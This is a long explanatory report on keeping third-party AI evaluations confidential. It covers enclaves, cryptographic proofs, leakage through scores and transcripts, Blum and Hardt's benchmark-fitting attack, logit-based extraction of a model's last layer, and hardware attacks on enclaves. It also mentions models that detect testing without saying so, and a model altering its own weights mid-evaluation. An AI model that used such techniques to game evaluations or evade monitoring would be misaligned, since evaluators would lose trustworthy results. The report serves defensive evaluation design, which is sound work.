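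The proofs were slow to generate in 2024. For a tiny language model with 250,000 weights, South and colleagues needed 2,781 seconds and a 219 GB key to prove one output token. Checking the proof took 2.69 seconds. A thousand one-token answers would have taken about 32 days to prove, though several machines could work in parallel.

Specialised systems have since handled much larger models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM took 388.3 seconds to prove one run of Llama-2-7B and 2.36 seconds to check the 183 kB proof. For Llama-2-13B, *DiFR* (2025) gives 803 seconds per run, plus 986 seconds to commit to the data. At 803 seconds per token, a 2,000-token answer would take over 18 days to prove. *NanoZK* (2026) describes separate proofs for each layer, which many machines can make at the same time. Checking the proofs for 12 layers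 takes about 22 milliseconds.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* also proposes a much faster method that commits to a whole run in 5.8 milliseconds and then reveals the values along one path through the model. Each proof contains some of the weights, so a developer who used the method for thousands of answers could reveal a significant part of the model.

### Choosing between hardware and cryptography

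Of the three options below, only enclaves are realistic for a frontier model. The hardware figures include those from the 2026 trial with GLM-5.1, described in the section on the pilots.

| | Enclave | MPC | Homomorphic encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| What secrecy depends on | The chip, its manufacturer and the software inside | The cryptography, usually semi-honest parties, and often a dealer or third party who doesn't collude | The cryptography and the evaluator's control of its key |
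| Architecture hidden from the evaluator | Yes, if the software is built for it | Usually not | Usually not |
| Example of cost | About 1% more time for Llama2-7B, 6.7% for GLM-5.1 | About 230 times as long for Llama2-7B, without preparation | 94.5 s on one H100 to read 128 tokens with Llama-3-8B |
| Largest model in these examples | About 744 billion weights | 13 billion | 8 billion |

MPC makes more sense for small proprietary models, such as a text classifier or a medical imaging model. Testing one can take about an hour, and a hospital may prefer that wait to trusting a chip manufacturer. A flaw in the chip can expose both the tests and the weights in an enclave, whereas MPC and homomorphic encryption work on ordinary chips without special protection. They can still fail if the software has a bug.

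Some systems combine methods. BumbleBee, for example, uses homomorphic encryption for matrix multiplication and MPC for non-linear steps. *EncFormer* (2026) says that converting data between the two often becomes the largest source of overhead in such systems.

Hardware could also offset some of MPC's weaknesses. Each side could run its half of a semi-honest protocol in an enclave on its own machine and use attestation to show the other side that it was following the protocol. A party that broke into its own enclave would find only random-looking shares, though it could then start to cheat. An enclave could also replace the dealer. It would never hold the weights or questions, but a participant who could read its random numbers could work out the other side's secret. Neither arrangement would make MPC fast enough for a frontier model.

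Methods that need less computation disguise the data instead of fully encrypting it, for example by shuffling the numbers. Das and colleagues cite attacks published in 2026 that recovered weights from a shuffling scheme and recovered inputs from a system that split a model between two computers.

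## What the results themselves reveal

Enclaves and cryptography can hide everything that happens during a test, but someone still has to see the result. The developer learns something about the questions from the model's score, and the evaluator learns something about the model from its answers. How much each learns depends on what they agree to release and how often.

### What a score tells the developer

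A score on n questions carries at most log2(n + 1) bits of information, the formula behind the earlier figure of 10 bits for 1,000 questions. If the developer instead learns whether its model passed or failed each question, there are 2^n possible patterns, which carry up to n bits. For a test of 1,000 questions, the options compare as follows:

| What the developer receives | Possible results | Maximum information |
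|---|---|---|
| One of five grades | 5 | 2.3 bits |
| Score rounded to a whole percentage | 101 | 6.7 bits |
| Exact score | 1,001 | 10 bits |
| Exact scores in ten categories of 100 questions | 101^10 | 67 bits |
| Pass or fail on each question | 2^1000 | 1,000 bits |

These are upper limits. If the developer already knows that the model has a 70% chance of answering each question correctly, the exact score provides only about 6 bits of information, because most of the 1,001 possible scores are very unlikely.

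A list of passes and failures lets a developer compare two versions of a model question by question, even though it doesn't reveal the text of the questions. This becomes a problem when the developer can submit many versions.

### Fitting a hidden test through its scores

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe a simple attack on machine learning competitions. Suppose a test has n yes-or-no questions and returns an exact score for each submission. An entrant who knows nothing about the subject can do the following:

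1. Submit k sets of random answers.
2. Keep the sets that score at least 50%.
3. For each question, submit the answer that most of the kept sets gave.

With 1,000 questions, a kept set beats 50% by about 1.3 points on average, by luck alone. The majority vote combines these small gains. Its expected score is roughly Φ(0.56 × √(k/n)), where k is the number of submissions, n is the number of questions and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That gives 57% after 100 submissions, 65.5% after 500 and 71% after 1,000. On new questions, the entrant would still get 50%.

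In the competitions Blum and Hardt considered, entrants can see the questions but not the answers. Hiding the questions as well doesn't prevent the attack. A developer could submit several programs, each using a different hash function to turn any question into a "random" answer, and then combine the programs that scored well without ever seeing the questions. No serious developer would submit such a program as its model, but ordinary development can gradually have a similar effect if engineers keep whatever changes raise the score.

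The danger comes from choosing each submission based on earlier scores, which statisticians call adaptivity. If the developer fixes all k models in advance, the error in the best score on n questions grows only as √(log k / n). This is the error that comes from picking the best of many private variants. With adaptive submissions, the error can grow as √(k/n). *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook, concludes that the usual statistical guarantees no longer give a useful bound once the number of submissions reaches the number of questions.

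Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, connect this problem directly to the number of bits released. If the developer has received b bits so far, they could have led it to at most 2^b different next models. If each of those models has a probability β of getting a misleading score, the probability that the next score misleads is at most

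2^b × β.

With 1,000 randomly chosen questions, the chance that a score is more than 10 points off is at most 2e^(−20), or about 4 in a billion. After two exact scores, 2^b is about a million, so the chance is still below 0.5%. After three, the upper limit exceeds 100%, so there is no guarantee. With 12,000 questions, the chance stays below 1% for 24 exact scores. These are worst-case limits, and a fourth score on the smaller test would probably still be within 10 points if the developer wasn't trying to exploit the test.

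### The Ladder and the reusable holdout

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, releases a new score only if it beats the best previous one by a margin η. Otherwise, it repeats the old best. It also rounds each new score to a multiple of η. With a margin of 5 points, the published score can rise only about 20 times, however many models the developer submits. The whole history of k submissions then carries at most

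(1/η + 2) × log2(4k/η) bits,

or about 285 bits for 100 submissions and 431 for 10,000. Exact scores could carry about 1,000 and 100,000 bits.

Blum and Hardt prove that, with a suitable margin, the Ladder's error is at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). They also prove that no method can guarantee an error smaller than the order of √(log k / n). For 1,000 questions, leaving out constant factors, the formulas give:

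| Submissions (k) | Exact scores, √(k/n) | Ladder | Lower limit for any method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| 10,000 | Over 1 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

Because the constants are missing, the growth down each column is more informative than the comparison across a row. The Ladder's guarantee hardly weakens as submissions rise from 10 to 10,000. But an error of 20 points would make most scores useless, so the proof alone is a poor reason to rely on the Ladder for a test of this size.

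The experiments are more encouraging. Blum and Hardt used a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin, based on how much two submissions differ from question to question. Under attack on 4,000 hidden labels, an ordinary leaderboard's scores quickly became inflated, while the Ladder's stayed within the range that chance would explain. They also reran a real Kaggle contest, with 1,785 submissions from 200 teams, and the Ladder changed only a few places in the top ten. That contest had little overfitting, so the result shows that the Ladder does little harm to a leaderboard whose scores are already reliable.

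The Ladder doesn't fit model evaluation perfectly. A developer could submit variants under several names, and *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of questions needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. The Ladder also repeats the old score when a new version does worse, whereas a safety evaluator needs to report the decline. The evaluator could give a regulator the true score and the developer only the Ladder's version, but this fails if the true score is published, as every result is in Schnabl and colleagues' design. An enclave that shuts down after each test also loses the previous best score, so the parties would need a signed record of it that nobody can reset unnoticed.

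Dwork and colleagues propose a reusable holdout, which requires a second set of questions that the developer can use freely. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, compares a model's results on the open and hidden sets. If the results are close, it reveals only that. If they differ, it returns the hidden-set result with carefully chosen random noise added. The number of queries it can answer grows exponentially with the number of hidden questions, as long as the developer doesn't overfit to the open set too often.

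AILuminate's practice and official sets would make a suitable pair. A developer could measure its model on the practice prompts, and an enclave could confirm that the official result was within, say, half a point of the practice score. An honest developer would then get a useful score, and the enclave would reveal only one bit of information.

### How much overfitting happens in practice

Real test sets have remained useful through far more reuse than the theory predicts. The image benchmark ImageNet has 50,000 test images, and researchers had reported hundreds of results on them by 2019, according to *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019). When another group collected new images by the same procedure, accuracy fell, but the models that did better on the old images generally did better on the new ones too. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test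 Set Overuse* (2019) describes the overfitting in that study as ranging from limited to non-existent.

The evidence from competitions is similar. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) said that Kaggle contests often showed significant overfitting, citing blog and forum discussions. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) recounts a later analysis of more than 100 Kaggle contests that found little evidence of substantial overfitting. This is better evidence because the analysis compared public and final rankings across many contests. In a US research programme on detecting hidden backdoors in AI models, teams repeatedly submitted detectors to a hidden test. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) found signs that some detectors had overfitted to their training data, but their test results weren't significantly better than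 their results on a separate holdout.

Researchers have suggested several reasons. Competing models tend to make the same mistakes, so 100 submissions explore much less than 100 random guesses would. Questions with many possible answers make lucky guesses rarer. Blum and Hardt point out that developers who use a test only to check whether they have beaten their previous best are effectively running the Ladder on themselves.

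This is reassuring about developers who aren't trying to exploit the scores, but less so about those who are. The evidence also comes mostly from contests with a single score, whereas evaluations of language models often report many. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) considers a leaderboard that tracks the best result under every possible weighting of several criteria. With a fixed number of criteria, the number of questions needed grows only with log k, where k is the number of submissions. If the number of criteria also grows in proportion to log k, the number of questions needed can grow with √k. For 10,000 submissions, log k is about 9 and √k is 100. The paper also demonstrates attacks on four language-model benchmarks that make the best score misleading and lead evaluators to pick the wrong model as the best.

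The ARC Prize competition shows how quickly released scores can add up. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), its organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024, and they acknowledged a risk of overfitting. Each score could have carried up to 6.7 bits, for a total of about 67,000 bits, though the scores were spread across many teams and no team saw them all.

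### Rules for releasing scores

The most useful rule is to set a limit, before the first test, on how many scores the developer receives. Ten scores on 12,000 questions are unlikely to cause much trouble, while 1,000 scores on 100 questions could. The limit should cover everything the developer submits, including variants under other names. Scores that the evaluator keeps to itself do not count toward the limit.

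On a test of 1,000 questions, rounding scores to the nearest whole percentage doesn't stop Blum and Hardt's attack. The attack still works if each reported score is within 1/√n of the true one, where n is the number of questions, and for 1,000 questions that is 3.2 percentage points. Reporting only a few broad grades reveals much less, but it can hide a real improvement or decline within a grade. The evaluator could give the developer a grade and share the exact score only with people who have no part in training the model.

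The evaluator should keep question-by-question results private and use some caution in releasing category scores. Category scores help a developer find a model's weaknesses, so withholding them may slow useful safety work. A reasonable compromise is to release them once, at the end of the evaluation, and then retire some of the questions.

Of these measures, only replacing questions removes the benefit of what the developer has already learned. But new questions may be harder or easier than the old ones, so the evaluator has to run some of the same models on both sets to keep scores comparable.

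### What transcripts tell the evaluator

The evaluator usually receives far more data than the developer does, because it has to grade the model's answers. But the answers are tiny compared with the weights. At one byte per weight, a model the size of GLM-5.1 takes up about 744 gigabytes.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, put GPT-4's vocabulary at about 100,000 tokens. One token from a vocabulary of that size carries at most log2(100,000) ≈ 17 bits. If the model writes 1,000 tokens in reply to each of 12,000 prompts, the transcripts can carry at most

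12,000 × 1,000 × 17 / 8 ≈ 25.5 million bytes,

or 25.5 megabytes. An evaluator would need about 29,000 such tests to carry away all the weights, even if every answer contained nothing else.

The comparison is very different if the evaluator also receives numbers from inside the model. The table below uses the same 12 million tokens and assumes that each layer passes on 8,192 two-byte numbers per token, as many as in the largest version of Meta's first LLaMA model.

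| What leaves for each token | Total for the test | Size relative to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| The token itself | 25.5 MB | 0.003% |
| Five probabilities, at four bytes each | 240 MB | 0.03% |
| Activations from one layer | 197 GB | 26% |
| A score for every token in the vocabulary | 2,400 GB | 323% |

A compromised system could also hide weights in answers that look normal. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking whether the real model could plausibly have produced each token. The check has to allow for some variation, because rounding and random sampling can change an answer even when the same model runs the same prompt. But that variation leaves much less room for a hidden message than the full 17 bits each token could otherwise carry.

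### How small releases exposed part of a model

The last row of the table contains a lot of repetition, which Carlini and colleagues exploited in 2024. A language model's last layer multiplies h internal numbers by a matrix W to produce a score for each of the l tokens in its vocabulary. Since l is much larger than h, most of those scores depend on the others. An attacker can find h, known as the hidden dimension, as follows:

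1. Send the model more than h random prompts.
2. Collect the full list of token scores for each prompt.
3. Calculate how many of the lists are independent, meaning that no combination of the others would produce them.

That number stops rising at h. For Pythia-1.4B, a public model, it stopped at 2,048. The same lists also reveal W, except for an unknown h × h matrix that mixes its columns.

Commercial APIs didn't return probabilities for every token, but some returned those of the top five and let customers raise the score of any token they chose. Carlini and colleagues pushed four tokens at a time into the top five, next to a fixed reference token, and used the results to reconstruct the full list. They recovered the last layer of OpenAI's ada, which has a hidden dimension of 1,024, for $4, and that of babbage, which has a hidden dimension of 2,048, for $12. Finding the hidden dimension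 of one version of GPT-3.5 cost about $200, and they estimated that recovering its whole last layer would have cost about $2,000. OpenAI confirmed the dimensions.

OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive, so these specific attacks are mostly no longer practical. Carlini and colleagues had suggested removing the option to adjust token scores, forbidding customers from combining it with probabilities, and adding noise. OpenAI had already stopped returning probabilities for the tokens in a customer's own prompt. Access to those probabilities would have made the attack even cheaper.

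These attacks remain a useful warning against judging a leak by its size. The last layer of the largest LLaMA model has about 262 million weights, or 0.4% of the total, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to other layers. But the hidden dimension, h, helps a rival estimate the size of the whole model, and it fits into two bytes, which is too little for any practical limit on output volume to block.

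The researchers also found versions of the attack that needed no probabilities, only the ability to adjust token scores and see which token came out. An evaluation should therefore restrict what the evaluator can ask as well as what it can take away. The approved program can enforce these limits without the developer reading the questions. It can fix the model's settings, cap the number and length of prompts, and reject any prompt chosen in response to earlier answers if the test doesn't need such prompts.

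### Controlling what leaves the enclave

Evaluators who want to examine a model's internals need some of the larger releases in the table. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, proposes two controls for such access. A standard interface gives the evaluator useful signals from inside the model without revealing the raw weights. Everything the evaluator wants to take away then passes through an egress pipeline, with rules that limit how much of the model the evaluator could extract.

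McCann-Sayles and Verma list the signals permitted in Pour Demain's similar design. These signals show what such an interface would have to control. The uses and risks below are illustrative.

| Signal | What an evaluator could use it for | What it could give away |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of activations | Looking for knowledge the model doesn't reveal in its answers | The width of a layer, and possibly its weights |
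| Answers after changing the activations | Testing whether an internal feature affects behaviour | How later layers respond to chosen inputs |
| Routing to specialised sub-networks | Finding which parts handle dangerous requests | The number of sub-networks and how the model chooses them |
| Input gradients, which measure how small changes to the input affect the output | Finding which words influenced an answer | Precise information about the calculation |

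Gradients are a particular concern. Carlini and colleagues cite a 2019 result in which gradients were enough to steal an almost exact copy of a small two-layer network. Such methods don't work on today's language models, partly because API customers can't measure gradients. An interface that supplied gradients would remove that obstacle, but the models' size and more complicated structure would still be obstacles.

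A simple egress rule sets a budget. If an evaluator may take away at most B bytes and the weights occupy W bytes, it can recover no more than about B/W of them from the output alone. With a budget of 1 gigabyte and 744 gigabytes of weights, that is 0.13%. Such a limit rests on several assumptions:

- All information leaves through the pipeline, with none escaping through running times or flaws in the hardware.
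- The budget covers every test. Ten evaluators who pooled their results could take away ten times as much.
- The weights are about equally valuable. A gigabyte may be enough for the most valuable layer.
- The thief wants the weights themselves. A rival could use the same gigabyte of answers to train an imitation.

Access to activations can easily break the third assumption. If an evaluator could copy the inputs and outputs of a single matrix multiplication, 8,192 independent examples would let them solve for an 8,192 × 8,192 matrix. At two bytes per number, those examples take up about 268 megabytes, well within the budget. An interface therefore needs rules about which signals an evaluator may combine, as well as a limit on their total size.

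It is often better to do the analysis inside the enclave. To find out whether a model recognises dangerous chemistry, for example, an evaluator could train a small classifier on the model's activations there and export only the classifier's accuracy. That would release a few bytes instead of many gigabytes of activations.

According to the paper, the enclave technology is ready for production, but developers still have to build and test the interface. The paper describes three ways to deploy the system, each of which distributes trust differently between the parties. Pour Demain's trial with GLM-5.1 demonstrated some access controls, but the model's weights are public, so nobody had much reason to try to get past them.

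### Why evaluators still need to read transcripts

Releasing only a single number would be safest for both sides, but the evaluator would then have little chance of noticing that something went wrong. For example, a model that returned empty answers because of a software fault could get an excellent safety score. In Trask and colleagues' diagram of the method, only aggregate metrics leave the enclave, but AVERI's graders worked from the full answers.

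Developers have little reason to object to sharing transcripts of ordinary text, which are a tiny fraction of the size of the weights and contain the same kind of text that paying customers receive every day. They have more reason to object to sharing material that customers don't get, such as answers from a model without its safety filters, or the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates models for deceptive behaviour, argues that outside evaluators need deeper access because models can notice that they are being tested, sometimes without mentioning it in their written reasoning.

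Random sampling is one compromise. The enclave could grade all 12,000 answers automatically and release 100 complete transcripts, chosen at random after the run. If the grader got 5% of the answers wrong, the chance that the sample would include at least one mistake would be 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99%. If it got 0.1% wrong, the chance would be only about 10%, which matters because safety evaluators often care most about rare failures.

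People could also read the transcripts without taking them away. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes clean rooms, which are isolated environments for analysing sensitive information, and clean teams, whose members can see confidential material but play no part in competitive decisions. These arrangements let a person follow up something strange, but they again require trusting that person. The terms also have to allow for unexpected findings. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that overly restrictive rules could stop evaluators from pursuing them, and recommends a procedure for requesting more access during an assessment. Each approved request would release more information, so the parties should probably reserve part of the egress budget.

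People who have read the transcripts can also reveal the test to the developer. A confidential report like the one AVERI gave Google might say in one sentence that a model gave dangerous instructions when the request was disguised as fiction. That sentence could help the developer fix a serious flaw, but it could also reveal how hundreds of hidden prompts worked, and no egress software would count it.

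## Where enclave protection fails and who must be trusted

The Gemini pilots relied on an enclave to stop Google from reading the test questions. Since 2025, researchers have broken Intel's and AMD's current server enclaves several times, using cheap equipment or none at all. Most of these attacks require control of the server, so the risk to an evaluation depends on who runs the server.

### Physical access to the memory

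The 2025 attacks tapped the wires between the processor and its encrypted memory with an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot.

*TEE Anchor* (2026) explains why the encryption wasn't enough. Under a given key, current enclaves always encrypt the same value at the same memory address identically, so an attacker can learn what an encrypted value means by watching it recur. Intel's older PC enclaves varied the encryption with every write but could protect only about 512 megabytes. Intel gave up that safeguard so that server enclaves could protect up to a terabyte.

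The costs below are for parts. The figures for the two DDR4 attacks come from SecurityWeek and from Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025), which gives a range of $50 to $1,000 for the pair.

| Attack | Memory type | Cost | Enclaves affected | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | $50 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Protected data in memory |
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | Up to $1,000 | Intel SGX | Data worked out from patterns in encrypted memory |
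| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from an AMD enclave |
| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 | $159 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | The memory of a TDX enclave, and a forged measurement |

TEE.fail matters most for evaluations because it undermines attestation. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, describe building their interposer from second-hand parts, when earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at about $170,000. They extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine that Intel's checks showed as fully up to date. With that key, they could sign a report describing any software on any computer, including one with no enclave. They also passed off an Nvidia attestation from another computer as their own, and ran AI software without protection while passing Nvidia's check. A dishonest host could use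 the same methods to show an evaluator a valid attestation, and the evaluator would then send the questions to an unprotected server.

*New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) notes that the attacker also needs control of the operating system's kernel. This is an obstacle for a thief who gets into a data centre, but not for the company that runs it.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) showed how to make writes to memory disappear, so that the processor reads old data as if it were new. Server enclaves don't check that encrypted data is current, so they don't detect this. On Intel's TDX, the researchers switched another customer's enclave into debug mode and copied its memory. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), this worked only in TDX's default mode. But the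 researchers also gave their own enclave the measurement of a trusted one, and that attack works in the stronger optional mode too. For an evaluator, the forged measurement is probably the greater danger, because the host could load a program that copies the test questions and pass it off as the approved one.

Intel and AMD decline to treat such attacks as flaws in their products. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that these physical attacks are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* gives the same answer to another physical attack. This position is consistent with the companies' documentation, but it leaves customers without a fix. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update can't change the memory encryption on existing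 chips.

The available remedy is to control where the machine is. Chuang and colleagues report that some operators now check that a chip sits in a secure cloud facility, or accept only particular chips known to be in safe places. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) develops the idea of verifying the data centre, and *TEE Anchor* proposes having organisations endorse enclaves across different technologies. These measures help against an outsider who buys a server and attacks it at home, but much less when the evaluator distrusts the data centre's owner. De Meulemeester and colleagues write that an attacker could also reach a guarded machine through rogue technicians, tampering during delivery or access compelled by law enforcement, and their interposer takes only minutes to install.

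### Side channels

A side channel reveals a secret through a visible effect of using it, such as how long a calculation takes or which parts of memory a program touches. An attacker usually needs to run software on the same machine to exploit one, and the host is best placed to do that. AMD's *TDXRay* describes research software that lets the host trace memory use inside an Intel enclave in fine detail. AMD considers these techniques already known and outside the protection it promises for its own enclaves. It advises writing programs whose behaviour doesn't depend on the secret.

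That is hard to do for a whole language model. For example, the software that splits text into tokens looks up word fragments in a table, so the pattern of lookups could reveal words from a test question. The weights are probably safer, since a model mostly performs the same operations whatever their values. But *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) reports that nobody has systematically studied side channels specific to language models in enclaves, so estimates of the risk are mostly guesses.

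Skyfall, an attack made public in November 2026, steals secrets more directly. A host that controls the hypervisor can make a protected machine fail to start, which leaves some of its data in the processor. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that the researchers recovered a disk-encryption key from a test machine this way. In an evaluation, a similar theft could expose the key that protects the weights. AMD lists a microcode fix dated August and planned to send firmware to server makers in November. *SKYFALL* attributes the attack partly to gaps in AMD's fixes for earlier flaws, so a patched chip may not stay safe for long.

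### Firmware

The other attack disclosed that week, Mior, targets AMD's firmware as it sets up the table that controls access to memory. The attacker needs control of the hypervisor and the BIOS (the software that starts the machine), plus a plug-in device such as a graphics card, all of which a cloud operator has. *Mior* (2026) says the attacker can then read and alter an enclave's memory or forge its attestation. The Hacker News reports that reading and altering memory worked in all 1,000 attempts. The team tested one Zen 5 chip and suspects that the two previous generations are also vulnerable. AMD has a fix but did not expect to send the final part to server makers until December.

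Evaluators can protect themselves against a known flaw by refusing to use machines with old firmware, if the firmware version can't be faked. WhatsApp's enclave system originally accepted whatever version the firmware reported. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* explains that WhatsApp's owner, Meta, now checks the version against an AMD-signed certificate, which compromised firmware can't forge.

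Even this check depends on a root secret inside the chip. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes extracting that secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors using software alone. Because the chip derives its signing keys from the secret, anyone who extracts it could presumably produce valid signatures for firmware that the machine isn't running. A patch can block the extraction, but a secret that has already been stolen stays compromised. The safest response is to stop accepting affected chips.

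### Software outside the measurement

Meta hired Trail of Bits, a security company, to audit the WhatsApp system before launch. The system runs AI features such as message summaries in AMD enclaves with Nvidia GPUs, and is meant to keep even Meta from reading the messages. The auditors found 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. Meta fully fixed 16 and partly fixed four. It left the other eight unfixed, all minor or informational, and explained why.

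Two of the findings involved data that the system loaded without measuring it. One concerned configuration files that the enclave read after its software had been measured. An insider at Meta could have used them to load malicious code that copied every message, and the attestation would still have looked valid. The other concerned tables, supplied by the host, that describe the machine's hardware to its operating system. A malicious host could have used them to describe fake devices with access to protected memory. Meta now restricts what the configuration files can contain, and its start-up software verifies the hardware tables so that tampering changes the measurement.

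Trail of Bits concludes that an enclave must either measure everything it loads or treat it as potentially hostile. An evaluation enclave loads data and code after it starts, including the weights, hidden inference code, questions and settings. A setting that turns on detailed logging could do as much damage as malicious code, so the parties need to approve the settings too.

Careless settings can also undo an enclave's protection. Miller describes a breach at Phala, a company that offers AI services from enclaves, where the server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. In the NEAR AI attack mentioned earlier, the model server's administrative function for updating weights could also run code sent to it. NEAR AI had never set a password for that function, and a flaw in another of its programs let an attacker reach it. Publishing code is weak protection unless someone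 with enough time and skill reviews it. Volunteer reviewers had noticed the missing password in August, three months before the attack, but had missed the two steps that made it exploitable.

### Would the enclave halt if a model changed its own weights?

Trask and colleagues suggest that an enclave would halt if a model altered its own weights. Trail of Bits' lesson is another reason to doubt this suggestion, which was already questioned in the section on the pilots.

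In the Gemini pilot, Google streamed the weights into the enclave as data during start-up, so a hash of the software identifies the program that received them but not the weights themselves. The program could also have hashed the weights as they arrived, but that hash would not reflect later changes to the copy in the GPU's memory. Such changes can be routine. NEAR AI's model server, for example, had a built-in function for replacing the weights of a running model.

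A mismatch between the weights' hash and the approved value wouldn't stop the machine by itself. A program that the model can't tamper with would have to recalculate the hash, compare it with the approved value and shut the machine down if they differed. If that program copied 80 gigabytes of weights back to the main processor at 10 gigabytes a second, each check would take at least eight seconds. The parties could run a check every few minutes, but a model could change its weights and restore them between checks. It would be better to keep the weights in memory that the model's software can't write to. Attestation alone provides neither the checking program nor the write-protected memory.

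### The attestation service

An attacker can also deceive the party that checks the enclave. WhatsApp's attestations originally contained no timestamp or random number from the user's device, so an attacker who broke into one enclave could have saved its attestation and keys and reused them indefinitely on a fake server anywhere. Meta fixed this by adding a random number from each connection.

A later problem may be harder to fix. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (July 2026) reported that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden had found a way to redirect a user's connection from a genuine enclave to a compromised machine. The checks described earlier are supposed to prevent this by tying the encryption key to the attestation. Sardar's team tested seven ways of tying them together in a widely used kind of encrypted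 connection, and none prevented the attack. WhatsApp's system was among those affected.

According to SC Media, the cause is that the protocol checks which software a server runs but not where the server is. A list of approved machines would help, for the same reason it helps against stolen attestation keys. Trail of Bits says Meta now publishes the identities of its authorised machines in external logs. An evaluation needs only a few machines for a few days, so its list should be much easier to draw up than WhatsApp's.

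### The French agency's assessment

ANSSI, the French government's cybersecurity agency, assessed enclaves on 1 October 2025, four weeks before AMD and Intel responded publicly to TEE.fail. ANSSI's *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) concludes that they can't protect data from a hostile administrator who carries out a targeted, active attack. The agency sorts attackers into four groups, which correspond to different people in an evaluation:

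| Attacker | In an evaluation | ANSSI's view of enclaves |
|---|---|---|
| Another customer on the same server | An unrelated company | A useful extra layer of protection |
| A malicious administrator | An engineer at the host | The only hardware protection on the market, but not sufficient against a targeted attack |
| Someone with physical access | A technician, or the host itself | No protection promised, so use a trusted host or your own hardware |
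| The manufacturer or a supplier | A chip company, or a state that coerces it | No protection promised |

ANSSI also found that customers of the confidential virtual machines available at the time couldn't verify the whole chain of software, because cloud companies supply some of it and don't always let outsiders inspect it. No enclave of this kind had gone through Common Criteria, the standard international security certification.

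The agency still recommends turning on enclave protection where it's available, because it makes many attacks harder. It also recommends that customers who distrust their cloud company use a separate provider for the key release described earlier. Supplying their own key to the cloud company's key service doesn't help, because they would still have to trust the company to use it properly. A separate provider adds another system that can fail, but in an evaluation a failure would only delay the test.

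### Who must not collude

Trask and colleagues argue that breaking an enclave's guarantees would require the cloud operator and the chip manufacturer to collude. Their argument is reasonable when the two have different interests. Intel would gain little from helping a cloud company steal test questions, and would risk its whole enclave business. But the argument assumes the operator can't break the enclave alone, and TEE.fail, DDRop and Mior all show that a skilled operator sometimes can.

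The argument is weaker still for the Gemini pilot, because Google was the developer, the host and the verifier. It could benefit from seeing the questions, had physical access to the machine, and decided whether the attestation was genuine. Without breaking any hardware or getting help from Intel or Nvidia, Google could have used its attestation service to approve a machine running different software, and AVERI would have had no independent evidence to contradict it. There is no sign that Google did this, but the two-company argument doesn't rule it out.

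NCC Group, a security company, reached a similar conclusion about Private AI Compute, a separate Google system that processes phone users' data in the cloud. Google commissioned the review, which took 100 person-days. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) reports strong protection against rogue employees but none against Google itself. Google runs the central system that verifies every enclave and could make it issue fraudulent approvals.

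Anderson and colleagues call this unavoidable because Google builds the chips that process the data, and a chipmaker can always add a way to extract that data. Their reasoning only partly applies to the Gemini pilot, which used Intel and Nvidia chips. AVERI could have checked the manufacturers' signatures itself if the system had given it the original hardware reports.

The table compares other arrangements, assuming that the approved software is sound. "Breaking the enclave" includes getting help from the chip manufacturer.

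| Arrangement | Who could read the questions | Who else could read the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Developer hosts and verifies | The developer | Nobody new |
| Developer hosts, evaluator verifies | The developer, by breaking the enclave | Nobody new |
| Evaluator hosts, developer verifies | Nobody new | The evaluator, by breaking the enclave |
| Neutral host, both sides verify | The host, by breaking the enclave | The host, by breaking the enclave |
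| Several neutral hosts, each running the whole test | Any one of the hosts, by breaking its enclave | Any one of the hosts, by breaking its enclave |

With a neutral host, the developer can't get the questions and the evaluator can't get the weights unless the host helps. A host probably has little interest in the questions, but the weights are valuable to almost anyone. Neutral hosts are also hard to find, since several of the largest cloud companies develop their own AI models. Google might reasonably prefer to trust an evaluator rather than a competitor.

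Using several hosts makes a false score less likely, because they would all have to report the same one, but gives both secrets more places to leak. The same is true of running the test on two enclave technologies, such as Intel's and AMD's. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of being able to break each, independently of the other. If the parties accept a score only when both enclaves report it, the chance that the attacker can forge one is

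0.05² = 0.25%.

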